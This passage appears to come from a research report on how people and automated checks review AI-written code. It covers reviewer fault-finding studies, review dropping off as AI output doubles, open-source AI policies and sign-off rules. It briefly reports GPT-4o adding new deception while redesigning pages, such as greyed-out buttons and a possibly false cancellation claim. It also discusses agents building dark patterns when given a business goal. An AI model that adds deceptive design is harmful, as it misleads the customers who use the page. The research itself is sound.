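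A team could try to create that signal by instructing its coding agent to stop and ask before it pre-selects an option or adds a step to a cancellation. A reviewer would then have to judge the trick itself instead of the page as a whole. But in the tasks where Operator stopped to ask, people still fell for the dark pattern nearly half the time.

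## How well do reviewers find faults in code that AI wrote?

Reviewers miss many faults in both human-written and AI-written code, and people seem to find slightly fewer in code they generated with AI than in code they wrote themselves. In the few experiments that have measured this, researchers planted logic errors or security flaws, not dark patterns or accessibility failures. In public repositories, reviewers of AI-written code comment mostly on whether it works and how tidy it is.

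### What code review achieved before AI

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to find a security flaw in which a program doesn't check the data it receives. For example, if a sign-up form passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, an attacker can type a database command instead of a name. The researchers describe this kind of flaw as easy to detect and fix. Many participants who missed it at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 still could not, so at most 59% ever found it. People did better when they could see how an attack might happen.

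*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Beller and colleagues that only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review affect what the code does. The rest make the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation. A long review discussion is therefore weak evidence that anyone has looked for serious faults.

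Review also has benefits besides finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists sharing knowledge, training new developers and keeping a team aware of what is changing. A new developer at the coffee company might learn how refunds work by reviewing a colleague's payment code and asking about it. This works best when the colleague understands the code, which is less certain if an AI system wrote it.

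### Finding planted errors in generated code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find errors in code they have generated with AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and software developers. Each received three small programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice from customer type and order size. They wrote the code for one task themselves, used an AI chat assistant for another, and only read the description of the third.

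The researchers then planted small errors in the participants' two programs and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. One kind of error changed a number by one, so that a discount might start at the eleventh item instead of the tenth. Another replaced a plus sign with a minus sign.

Participants found an average of 11% more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and they finished 20% faster. With so few participants, the true difference in errors found could be considerably larger or close to zero. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well, though this may be partly because weaker programmers rely more on an assistant.

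Participants had several advantages over a reviewer at work. They knew that the code contained errors, and each task required only one short piece of code, which they had just produced. They also used a chat assistant, which leaves more of the work to the person than a coding agent does. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or an agent. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about the contents and purpose of their own code.

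It matters that developers understand the code they generate with AI, because they may be its only reviewers. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public GitHub projects, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had only one human reviewer, the developer who had set the agent to work.

### Whether reviewers are stricter with AI

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence before they approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

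Experiments that label code as AI-made give less reason for confidence in reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Each piece came with a note on whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use changed neither the reviewers' ratings of the code nor the number of comments they left.

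Some reviewers may have overlooked the note, since few mentioned AI in their feedback. Almost all the reviewers used AI to write code themselves, so they may have regarded it as normal. They did, however, rate the same code higher when its supposed author was senior. If a senior developer submits an agent's code under her own name, her reputation could make the code look better than it is.

Butler and colleagues measured ratings and comments, not how many bugs reviewers found. But some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. A company could introduce the same rule, but a reviewer can satisfy it by suggesting a better variable name.

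Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But they didn't seem to read those parts more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped, since the jumps are shorter when people read closely. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but chose not to measure whether participants found them.

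The extra time might still help, because Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Tang and colleagues (not the team that tested Operator) with 28 students. Telling the students that AI had written the code made them check it more and improved some aspects of their performance.

Rahman and colleagues describe a larger experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some of them wrong. Labelling a change as human-made or AI-made had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. If this finding holds, asking an agent to make smaller and simpler changes would probably help reviewers more than telling them that an agent made the change.

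### Insecure code and overconfidence

Some of the earliest evidence about AI-written code concerns the developer who accepts it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people several security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

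AI assistants have improved a great deal since then, and even at the time the size of the effect was uncertain. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs. But developers could still be overconfident when they use newer assistants, and a developer who is sure that the code is secure has little reason to ask a colleague to check it.

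Reviewers may also be looking for the wrong faults. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code by human developers with code by three AI models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems, which reviewers have traditionally spent most of their effort on. A reviewer who treats tidiness as a sign of quality could easily approve an insecure program.

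### What happens in real projects

*SWE-chat* (2026) examines real users' work with coding agents. The security scanner Semgrep found that vibe-coded changes introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. The rate for joint work was therefore only about 1.2 times the rate for people alone (3.8 ÷ 3.2). This fits the idea that people prevent faults when they stay involved. But people may also choose vibe-coding for projects where they care less about security, and a scanner can miss vulnerabilities or raise false alarms.

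Code review records show what reviewers discuss, but not the faults they miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. A person reviewed code that an agent had openly submitted in only 6,519 of them (2.3%). The study counted AI-generated code as human-written if a developer submitted it under their own name.

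Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference was about 0.2 comments. This is weak evidence of extra scrutiny because the difference is small and the count includes the agents' own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't, which annoyed the reviewer.

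Zhong and colleagues also report that the reviewer's opening comments led directly to a code change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, but only 17.5% of those about agents' code. About 66% of the conversations about agents' code continued after the opening comments, while almost none of those about human-written code did. Of the 34% that ended there, about half led to a change (17.5 ÷ 33.6 = 52%), which is close to the rate for human-written code. The lower overall rate therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore most of what reviewers tell them.

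The types of comments differed more clearly. Questions about the purpose or design of the code made up 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code, but 17% of their comments on agents' code. Reviewers were also more likely to give a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (32.6% for agents, 11.7% for humans). They may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, but such questions are one way a team learns how its product works.

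### Whether reviewers mention harm to users

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted comments on AI agents' pull requests by subject, starting with 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests. Software grouped the comments by wording, the researchers combined the groups into 12 themes with ChatGPT's help, and another AI model assigned each comment to one theme. The table covers the 19,007 comments that received a valid label.

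| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and whether the code works | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14.0% |
| Documentation and logs | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or rejecting changes | 10.0% |
| Testing | About 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security, safety and reliability | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | About 1% |
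| Automated testing and release workflows | 0.6% |
| Command-line tools | Under 1% |

Neither the themes nor their main keywords mention accessibility, deception or any other harm to users. "Safety" is a keyword, but it appears beside words such as "vulnerability" and "attack", so it probably refers to protecting the system.

Reviewers may still raise accessibility problems sometimes. The AI model had to assign each comment to one of the 12 themes, so it may have put a comment about an unlabelled button under features or documentation. Many of the projects may also have no user interface. But if reviewers had often discussed accessibility, it would probably have appeared among the keywords.

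Some of the comments Haider and Zimmermann studied may also not come from people, since they don't describe filtering out bots. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments on agents' pull requests and kept 2,735 after removing those that were written by bots, weren't in English or had no real content, such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Comments also cover only a small part of what agents submit. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests.

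### What practitioners believe

Agarwal and colleagues studied why review of AI-written code might fail. They used AI models to label the opinions in 3,100 public documents about code review, including blog posts and Reddit discussions. They then worked largely by hand to turn these labels into a theory of how 26 factors affect one another.

The paper claims that AI code often looks more trustworthy than it is. The code is clean and follows the usual conventions, so reviewers read it less closely and miss faults they would have looked for in clumsier code. Scepticism about AI can counteract this, and people become more sceptical when they see its output vary from one attempt to the next.

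Another claim is that AI code is harder to judge because no person worked out the reasons behind it. A reviewer can ask a human author why the code works as it does, but may have to reconstruct the purpose of an agent's code, which is slow and tiring. A reviewer who doesn't know the purpose will also find it hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

Both claims are plausible, but the documents show only that practitioners make them. Agarwal and colleagues say their theory still needs testing and that some of the documents may be advertising or AI-generated. Researchers could test the claim about appearances by planting the same fault in a polished and a clumsy version of a program and comparing how many reviewers find it in each.

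Knowing the code's purpose may not help reviewers much in spotting dark patterns, since the coffee company's cancellation page does what its brief asked. But a reviewer who read the prompt would also learn that the agent had a business goal, and such goals made dark patterns more common in Chen and colleagues' audit. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the AI labels included a prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants used in their review. Developers could easily attach their prompts to pull requests.

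### Surveys of production failures

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Leaders at US technology companies rated AI-generated code as better than their own staff's code at the time of review, but a large majority of their organisations had had at least one production failure linked to AI code in the previous six months. According to New Relic, AI code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in live systems as human code that a colleague has reviewed.

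This is weak evidence about how well reviewers find faults. Leaders may not know what caused a failure, and when AI writes most of the code, most companies will eventually have a failure linked to AI-written code. If AI wrote two thirds of a company's code, and that code caused twice as many problems as the human-written third, both would have the same rate of problems.

The comparison with reviewed human code is also unfair to AI, because most teams in the survey often released AI code without checking it line by line. The difference may therefore come from skipping review. Nearly all the leaders agreed that companies should monitor their live systems more closely, a conclusion that benefits New Relic. They may be right, but the survey can't show how many faults a careful reviewer would have caught.

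### What a diff doesn't show

Reviewers usually look at a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds or removes. Part of the diff for the coffee company's cancellation page might look like this, with a plus sign before each new line:

```diff
+ <button class="btn-primary">Keep my coffee coming</button>
+ <span class="link-muted" onclick="openStep('pause')">
+   Continue to cancel
+ </span>
```

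A reviewer can't see from the diff that the cancel link is too pale or that the green button is far larger than the link. The link's colour depends on the style "link-muted", which the company may have defined years ago in a file that this change doesn't modify.

The word "pause" is a clue that the link doesn't lead to a cancellation. To confirm this, the reviewer would have to find the box that the link opens, which may also be in an older file. Only a reviewer who recognises a `span` as a plain text container will see the keyboard fault in the diff. Others will see text that responds to a click, as intended.

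Reviewers sometimes look at code outside the diff, but they rarely mention it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that only 6.5% named existing code outside the change. This figure must understate how often reviewers look at other files, since they can open one without commenting on it. Even a reviewer who reads every relevant file has to imagine the page the code will produce.

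People still need to look at the page when automated tests cover its interface. When Dorner and colleagues asked developers what they expect to review in five years, the largest increase was for code that tests graphical interfaces. Such a test might simulate a click on "Continue to cancel" and confirm that the next box opens. The cancellation page would pass, because the test doesn't check whether the box lets anyone cancel.

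The coffee company would help the reviewer more by attaching a working preview of the page to the pull request, so that she could try to cancel a test membership herself.

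## What happens when AI produces more than people can review?

When developers at one software company doubled their output with AI, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved most of the rest without comment, and nearly a third of all changes had no human review. Open-source projects and companies have responded to this kind of pressure with rules about disclosure, ownership and sign-off, but no one yet seems to have tested whether the rules reduce harm.

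### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

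The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rose by a factor of 1.5 while those colleagues' output rose by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of AI would be 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

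The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra changes therefore seem to have been real work that needed checking, although the number of lines doesn't show how useful that work was.

### Less time for each change

The number of pull requests per author rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company's total grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer who spent the same hours on review as before would have about half as much time for each pull request. Since the median pull request was also about 1.7 times as long, the time per line would fall by roughly 70%.

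The company avoided some of this extra load on reviewers by letting more changes through without human review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the human-review shares to 100 pull requests before the surge and the corresponding 310 after it.

| | Before (of 100) | April 2026 (of 310) |
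|---|---|---|
| A person left a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

These counts are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not start from the same months as the total. They suggest that people commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes without any human review increased ninefold.

The median reviewer left written comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Almost all the extra reviews therefore left no record of what the reviewer checked. Some of these silent approvals may still have been careful, since a reviewer can read a ten-line fix closely and have nothing to add.

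Changes that did receive written comments also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest 10% took more than about 63 hours from the first saved version of the code to the final decision. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review.

Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to receive human review. The labeled changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. By the end of the period, about 90% of all changes carried the label.

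### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. If weaker review had let many serious faults through, developers would probably have had to revert more often. He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the number of reverts can grow even when their share stays flat. The researchers' model implies that AI use at the level of April 2026 led each developer to open 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. The share of reverts would then fall to 78% of its earlier level (1.4 ÷ 1.8), while their number rose by 40%.

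Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features. The researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount, so they may just have been busier.

Changes are also reverted only when someone notices a fault and wants it fixed. If a change breaks the coffee company's checkout, sales stop and someone will undo it within the hour. But a change that hides the way to cancel may look like a success, and a blind member who can't use the page may give up without telling anyone. A flat revert rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI-assisted changes are adding dark patterns or accessibility failures.

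The loss of human reviews may also have done little harm, either because those reviews caught few faults or because the AI reviewers caught as many as people would have. The study can't distinguish either possibility from harm that nobody recorded.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, though people may have reviewed some of these without leaving a record. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

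Much of this apparent neglect of AI-written code reflects how the projects treat all code. In repositories with pull requests from both people and agents, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

Duma and colleagues also counted silent approvals as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart. If He and colleagues had applied that rule to human reviewers, 61% of the changes at their company would have counted as lacking human review before the surge, and 79% by the end.

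Human involvement differed more in form than in amount. People reviewed 16.5% of the human-written pull requests without help from AI, but only 5.7% of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written work. Counting human comments therefore exaggerates how much people evaluate what agents produce.

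Agarwal and colleagues found a similarly small gap in merged work. On average, 34.5% of a project's agent-written pull requests merged without human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones. They point out that the amount of independent review depends on who counts as the author. The developer who set the agent to work is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. A company that wants to catch harm should probably treat the agent as a tool, because the person who wrote the instruction "Keep churn low" has already decided what the page is for.

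A few people may account for much of the unreviewed AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

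Developers who run fleets of agents had the lowest review rate, at under 30%, or about 40% when the analysis covered only repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so they may have worked with relatively little review all along. However, they can now produce far more code.

Newcomers' work may also get too little attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review, and that 67.5% came from people who had no ownership of the code they were changing. Their work went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work. The opposite was true when people worked without AI. This is worrying if the changes carried similar risks, because people who don't know a codebase are less likely to notice what an agent has broken.

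### Pressure on open-source projects

The people who decide what goes into an open-source project, called maintainers, are often volunteers. Almost anyone can send them a change to review, and AI has made that much easier. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, compare the result to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. ("Slop" is low-quality AI output.)

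For six years, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Maintainers once found a real flaw in about one of every six reports they read, but that share fell to one in twenty or thirty. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

To see whether the problem was widespread, Afroz and colleagues collected weekly data from 294 popular projects. They used a statistical model to forecast 2025 from the pattern of 2023 and 2024, then compared the forecast with what happened. There were 6.8% more pull requests than expected, and the share that merged was about 1% lower. Among people who contributed to a project only once, the share that merged was 18.2% lower, a fall from roughly 50% to 40%.

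The average increase was small, at fewer than two extra pull requests a week per project, or about 520 in total. Some projects had much larger increases. For example, the weekly average for Kibana, a data visualisation tool, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

The drop for one-time contributors is more striking, but the method can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025. The researchers didn't observe which contributors had used AI. Maintainers who had become suspicious of strangers may also have rejected some good work.

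Afroz and colleagues then asked 229 practitioners which of 11 responses their projects were likely to adopt. The most popular were stricter automated checks (73%) and closing submissions with obvious warning signs without review (71%). Only 34% expected to rotate the work of sorting submissions or share it with more of the community. The researchers warn that low-effort defences may affect newcomers' rough first attempts most. A project that drives newcomers away will have fewer experienced reviewers in a few years.

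### Rules for contributors

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) checked 1,000 of the most popular active GitHub repositories and found that 118 had policies on AI-assisted work. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require human involvement. Across all 1,000 repositories, only 6% require disclosure and 9% require human involvement.

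The requirements vary in strength. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and to understand the code well enough to explain it without AI. Other projects ask for disclosure only if AI's contribution was "significant" or "substantial", which contributors could easily interpret differently. The 51% figure may be slightly too high, because Hora and Robbes list the software project Electron as an example of required disclosure, but the policy text they quote only encourages it.

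*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a later count of 281 policies, found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or answering questions. But 56.6% do not specify who is accountable for the contribution, so some projects require human involvement without assigning responsibility for the result. By contrast, the policy of Mastodon, a social network, makes the human contributor solely responsible.

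Projects adopt these policies mainly to protect the people who maintain the code and the way they work together. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found that the policies aim to save maintainers' attention, keep contributors accountable, keep review conversations meaningful, address legal and quality concerns, and help newcomers learn. Preventing harm to users presumably falls under quality, but it isn't a separate aim.

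According to Afroz and colleagues, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires AI-assisted contributions to carry a human sign-off and an "Assisted-by" tag, which keep them transparent and legally accountable. The project also redirected duplicate AI-generated reports of security flaws away from its private security list.

Sign-off has a narrower meaning in kernel development than in most companies. A contributor who adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. This helps if someone later disputes where the code came from, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested the code.

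### What makes a generated change reviewable

Reviewers can also save time by requiring contributors to do more before a review starts. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report further answers from what appears to be the same survey of 239 practitioners as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They call a change reviewable if it comes with enough context, evidence and human involvement for a reviewer's effort to be productive. Even a correct change can be unreviewable if nobody can explain it. The answers point to four requirements:

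- *A rationale.* Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 56.9% require a clear description or intent, and 64.9% would postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description.
- *A bounded scope.* A very large pull request that nobody has divided into clear parts would lead 51.0% to postpone or skip it.
- *Validation.* Two thirds (66.5%) want automated checks or tests to pass first, and 51.0% would postpone or skip a change in behaviour that comes without tests.
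- *A named owner.* Evidence that a known person will maintain the code is a requirement for 41.8%.

Passing the tests isn't enough for many reviewers, especially when AI wrote the code. The survey asked about changes that supposedly reorganise code without altering what it does. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept such a change from a human without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept one from an AI. The survey's design may exaggerate the difference, because the question about AI specifically mentioned additional *human* explanation and always came second.

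These statements describe what reviewers want, but reviewers with a long queue may behave differently. Rahman and colleagues also didn't test whether changes that meet the requirements contain fewer faults.

Some respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change. One of them would ask for evidence from a screen reader, or from the information the browser passes to it, before reviewing AI-written accessibility work. At the coffee company, such a rule would make the developer test the cancellation page with a screen reader before asking a colleague to review it, and he would probably find the keyboard fault himself.

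But the four requirements wouldn't necessarily expose the dark patterns. The rationale for the cancellation page is to keep churn low, the change affects one page, the tests pass, and the product manager is happy to take responsibility for it. The company would also have to require information about the effect on customers, such as how many steps it takes to join and to leave.

### Amazon's sign-off rule

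The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that in March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed, as one of the causes, new uses of generative AI for which good safeguards didn't fully exist yet.

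Amazon has disputed the link, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. The two accounts could partly overlap, since an engineer can follow bad advice from an AI system and then write the faulty code by hand, but one incident isn't enough to show a trend. The briefing was internal, so its writers had less reason to protect Amazon's image, but they may have been relying on early guesses. Amazon's public statement may rest on better information, though the company has an interest in defending its AI tools. Outsiders would need the incident records to know which account is right.

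If AI wrote none of the faulty code, stricter review of AI-written code would not have prevented the outages. A senior engineer might still have prevented the one outage that involved AI, if she had recognised that the change was based on wrong advice.

The rule also makes senior engineers' time the new limit on output. Suppose a senior engineer signs off five changes a week from each of five colleagues and spends 20 minutes on each change. That takes her a little over eight hours a week. If her colleagues double their output, it takes almost 17. She can let the queue grow, give up other work or look at each change more briefly. The company that He and colleagues studied had longer queues at first, and later let more changes skip human review. A hurried senior engineer is also prone to automation bias, and her sign-off may be more useful for assigning blame than for finding faults.

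Engineers can also easily evade a rule for AI-assisted changes by not disclosing that they used AI. And if AI contributes to nearly every change, the rule no longer helps senior engineers decide which changes to review first. It might work better to require senior sign-off for any change that affects payments, personal data or cancellation, whether or not AI helped write it.

### Whether sign-off reduces harm

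None of these studies measured whether a sign-off rule reduces harm. The closest evidence is a study of project policies by Chen and colleagues (not one of the dark-pattern audits), summarised by Rahman and colleagues. Projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use, richer review discussions and differences in code quality. This is only an association, and projects that write a policy may already be better run. More disclosure and discussion also don't necessarily reduce harm to users.

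The Decoder's article describes Amazon's rule when it was new, so it reports no results. Even if outages became rarer afterwards, the rule might not be the reason. Companies often change several things at once after a run of incidents, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a more normal one anyway.

A large company could test a sign-off rule by introducing it in some teams a few months before others and comparing the harm that reaches customers. It would need to count more than outages and reverts. With the coffee company's cancellation page, for example, it could count the members who tried to cancel and failed. The company could also plant a few known faults in a test copy of the product, submit them for sign-off along with the real changes, and record how many of the planted faults the senior engineers stop.

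## Can automated checks replace the human reviewer?

Automated checks can replace human reviewers for faults that someone can define in advance. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in a large sample of open-source changes, but they do worse when recognising a fault requires knowledge from outside the change. People still have to decide what is fair to a customer. How much a human reviewer adds depends on whether she looks for what the software missed.

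### The case for not reading the code

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book about writing code that people can easily read. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he doesn't read any of the code his AI agents write, because this is the only way he can benefit from their speed. The programmer Mark Seemann quotes the post in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026). Martin relies on a long series of automated checks instead, including:

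- *unit tests*, which run a small part of the program and compare the result with the right answer;
- *Gherkin tests*, which describe a situation, an action and the expected result in structured everyday language;
- *test coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests;
- *mutation testing*, in which software puts small faults into the code on purpose to see whether any test fails.

There is a strong argument for replacing human reviewers with automated checks. People often miss dark patterns and security flaws even when looking for them, and they approve many changes without comment. Software applies the same checks to every change, however late in the day.

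Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code is correct, then reflected that reading code had never been foolproof either. He thinks AI-run development doesn't have to be perfect, only better than development by people. He sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim it has happened yet.

People can review code much better than they usually do. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1976 report that formal inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. But those inspections involved trained moderators and meetings, and few companies could afford them for every change an agent makes.

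### What the tests leave out

The weak point of Martin's method is the choice of tests. Seemann writes that the most common mistake in test-based development is failing to write a test, and that programmers may not realise it is missing. High coverage doesn't rule out missing tests. In an earlier post, *critiquing tests* (2026), he calls coverage a useless target because it is easy to game. For example, a test can run every line of the coffee company's cancellation page without checking whether the membership ends. Mutation testing would expose that weak test, but it only alters code that exists, so it can't show that the page lacks a way to cancel.

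In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026), a developer who works much as Martin does, bases his tests on a detailed specification. His agent uses it to write test cases in everyday language before writing any code, then turns them into a script that runs without the AI model. The model can't make up a passing result, but Bouchery accepts that the result is only as good as the test. Martin, by contrast, throws his specifications away, according to the blog Arrange Act Assert. It describes a conversation in which the programming teacher Matt Pocock pointed out to Martin that agents could still build the wrong thing.

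Martin has since changed part of his approach. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), whose title uses Martin's nickname, reports that he wrote on 19 August that he "barely" looks at the code and that controlling the agents is hard work. In September, *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) described Martin's harness, the set of constraints around his agents, as "obviated", or no longer needed. Seemann likewise writes that Martin "walked back on his harness use". These remarks concern the checks, so they aren't evidence that he has gone back to reading code.

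Even a very reliable process will occasionally let a serious fault through, and Seemann expects courts to look for a person to blame. He imagines a programmer telling a judge that the LLM wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the programmer signed off on the release. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), another post on his blog, cites James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. But Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat people who approve an AI system's mistake in good faith.

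### Removing dark patterns automatically

In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to remove dark patterns rather than building a tool to flag them. They made 22 manipulative designs, ranging from single elements to whole pages, and four fair ones. They gave GPT-4o the code of each design and asked it to make the design less manipulative, then repeated the request on each new version, for ten rounds in all. They ran this ten-round process five times per design.

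They tried two versions of the first request. One was "Make that less manipulative", and the other added 12 rules, which they wrote after seeing the short version's mistakes. Both worked best after three rounds. The table shows the results for the manipulative designs at that point.

| Result after three rounds | Short request | With 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
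| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Unchanged or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Broken page or other serious error | 16% | 3% |

With the rules, 91% of the redesigns were less manipulative than the originals, but about a fifth of those still contained some manipulation. The researchers rated the redesigns themselves on a five-point scale. Two of them discussed each redesign from the short request until they agreed, but only one rated the redesigns from the longer version. They also tested the rules on the designs that had revealed the mistakes, so the rules may work less well on other pages.

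GPT-4o sometimes added new deception. With the short request, it often removed the shaming words from a refusal button but then made one of the buttons look greyed out. The rules stopped this, but GPT-4o still sometimes added a claim that customers could cancel a subscription at any time. If that claim is false, the new page may mislead people more than the old one. GPT-4o also reversed the meaning of a trick question once and didn't correct the mistake in the remaining rounds.

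The designs covered only interface interference and social engineering, which depend largely on wording and appearance. Schäfer and colleagues expect obstruction, sneaking and forced action to need a different approach, because rewriting the visible page often can't remove them. For example, GPT-4o could make the two options on the coffee company's cancellation page equally prominent, but members still couldn't leave if the second option led only to a pause.

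Manipulative wording is also what people need the least help detecting. Schäfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, given definitions and examples, identified about 93% of the dark patterns in short texts. But participants in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' study were already good at noticing messages that pressured them. They often missed bundled consent, so detecting it would be a more useful test of an automated checker.

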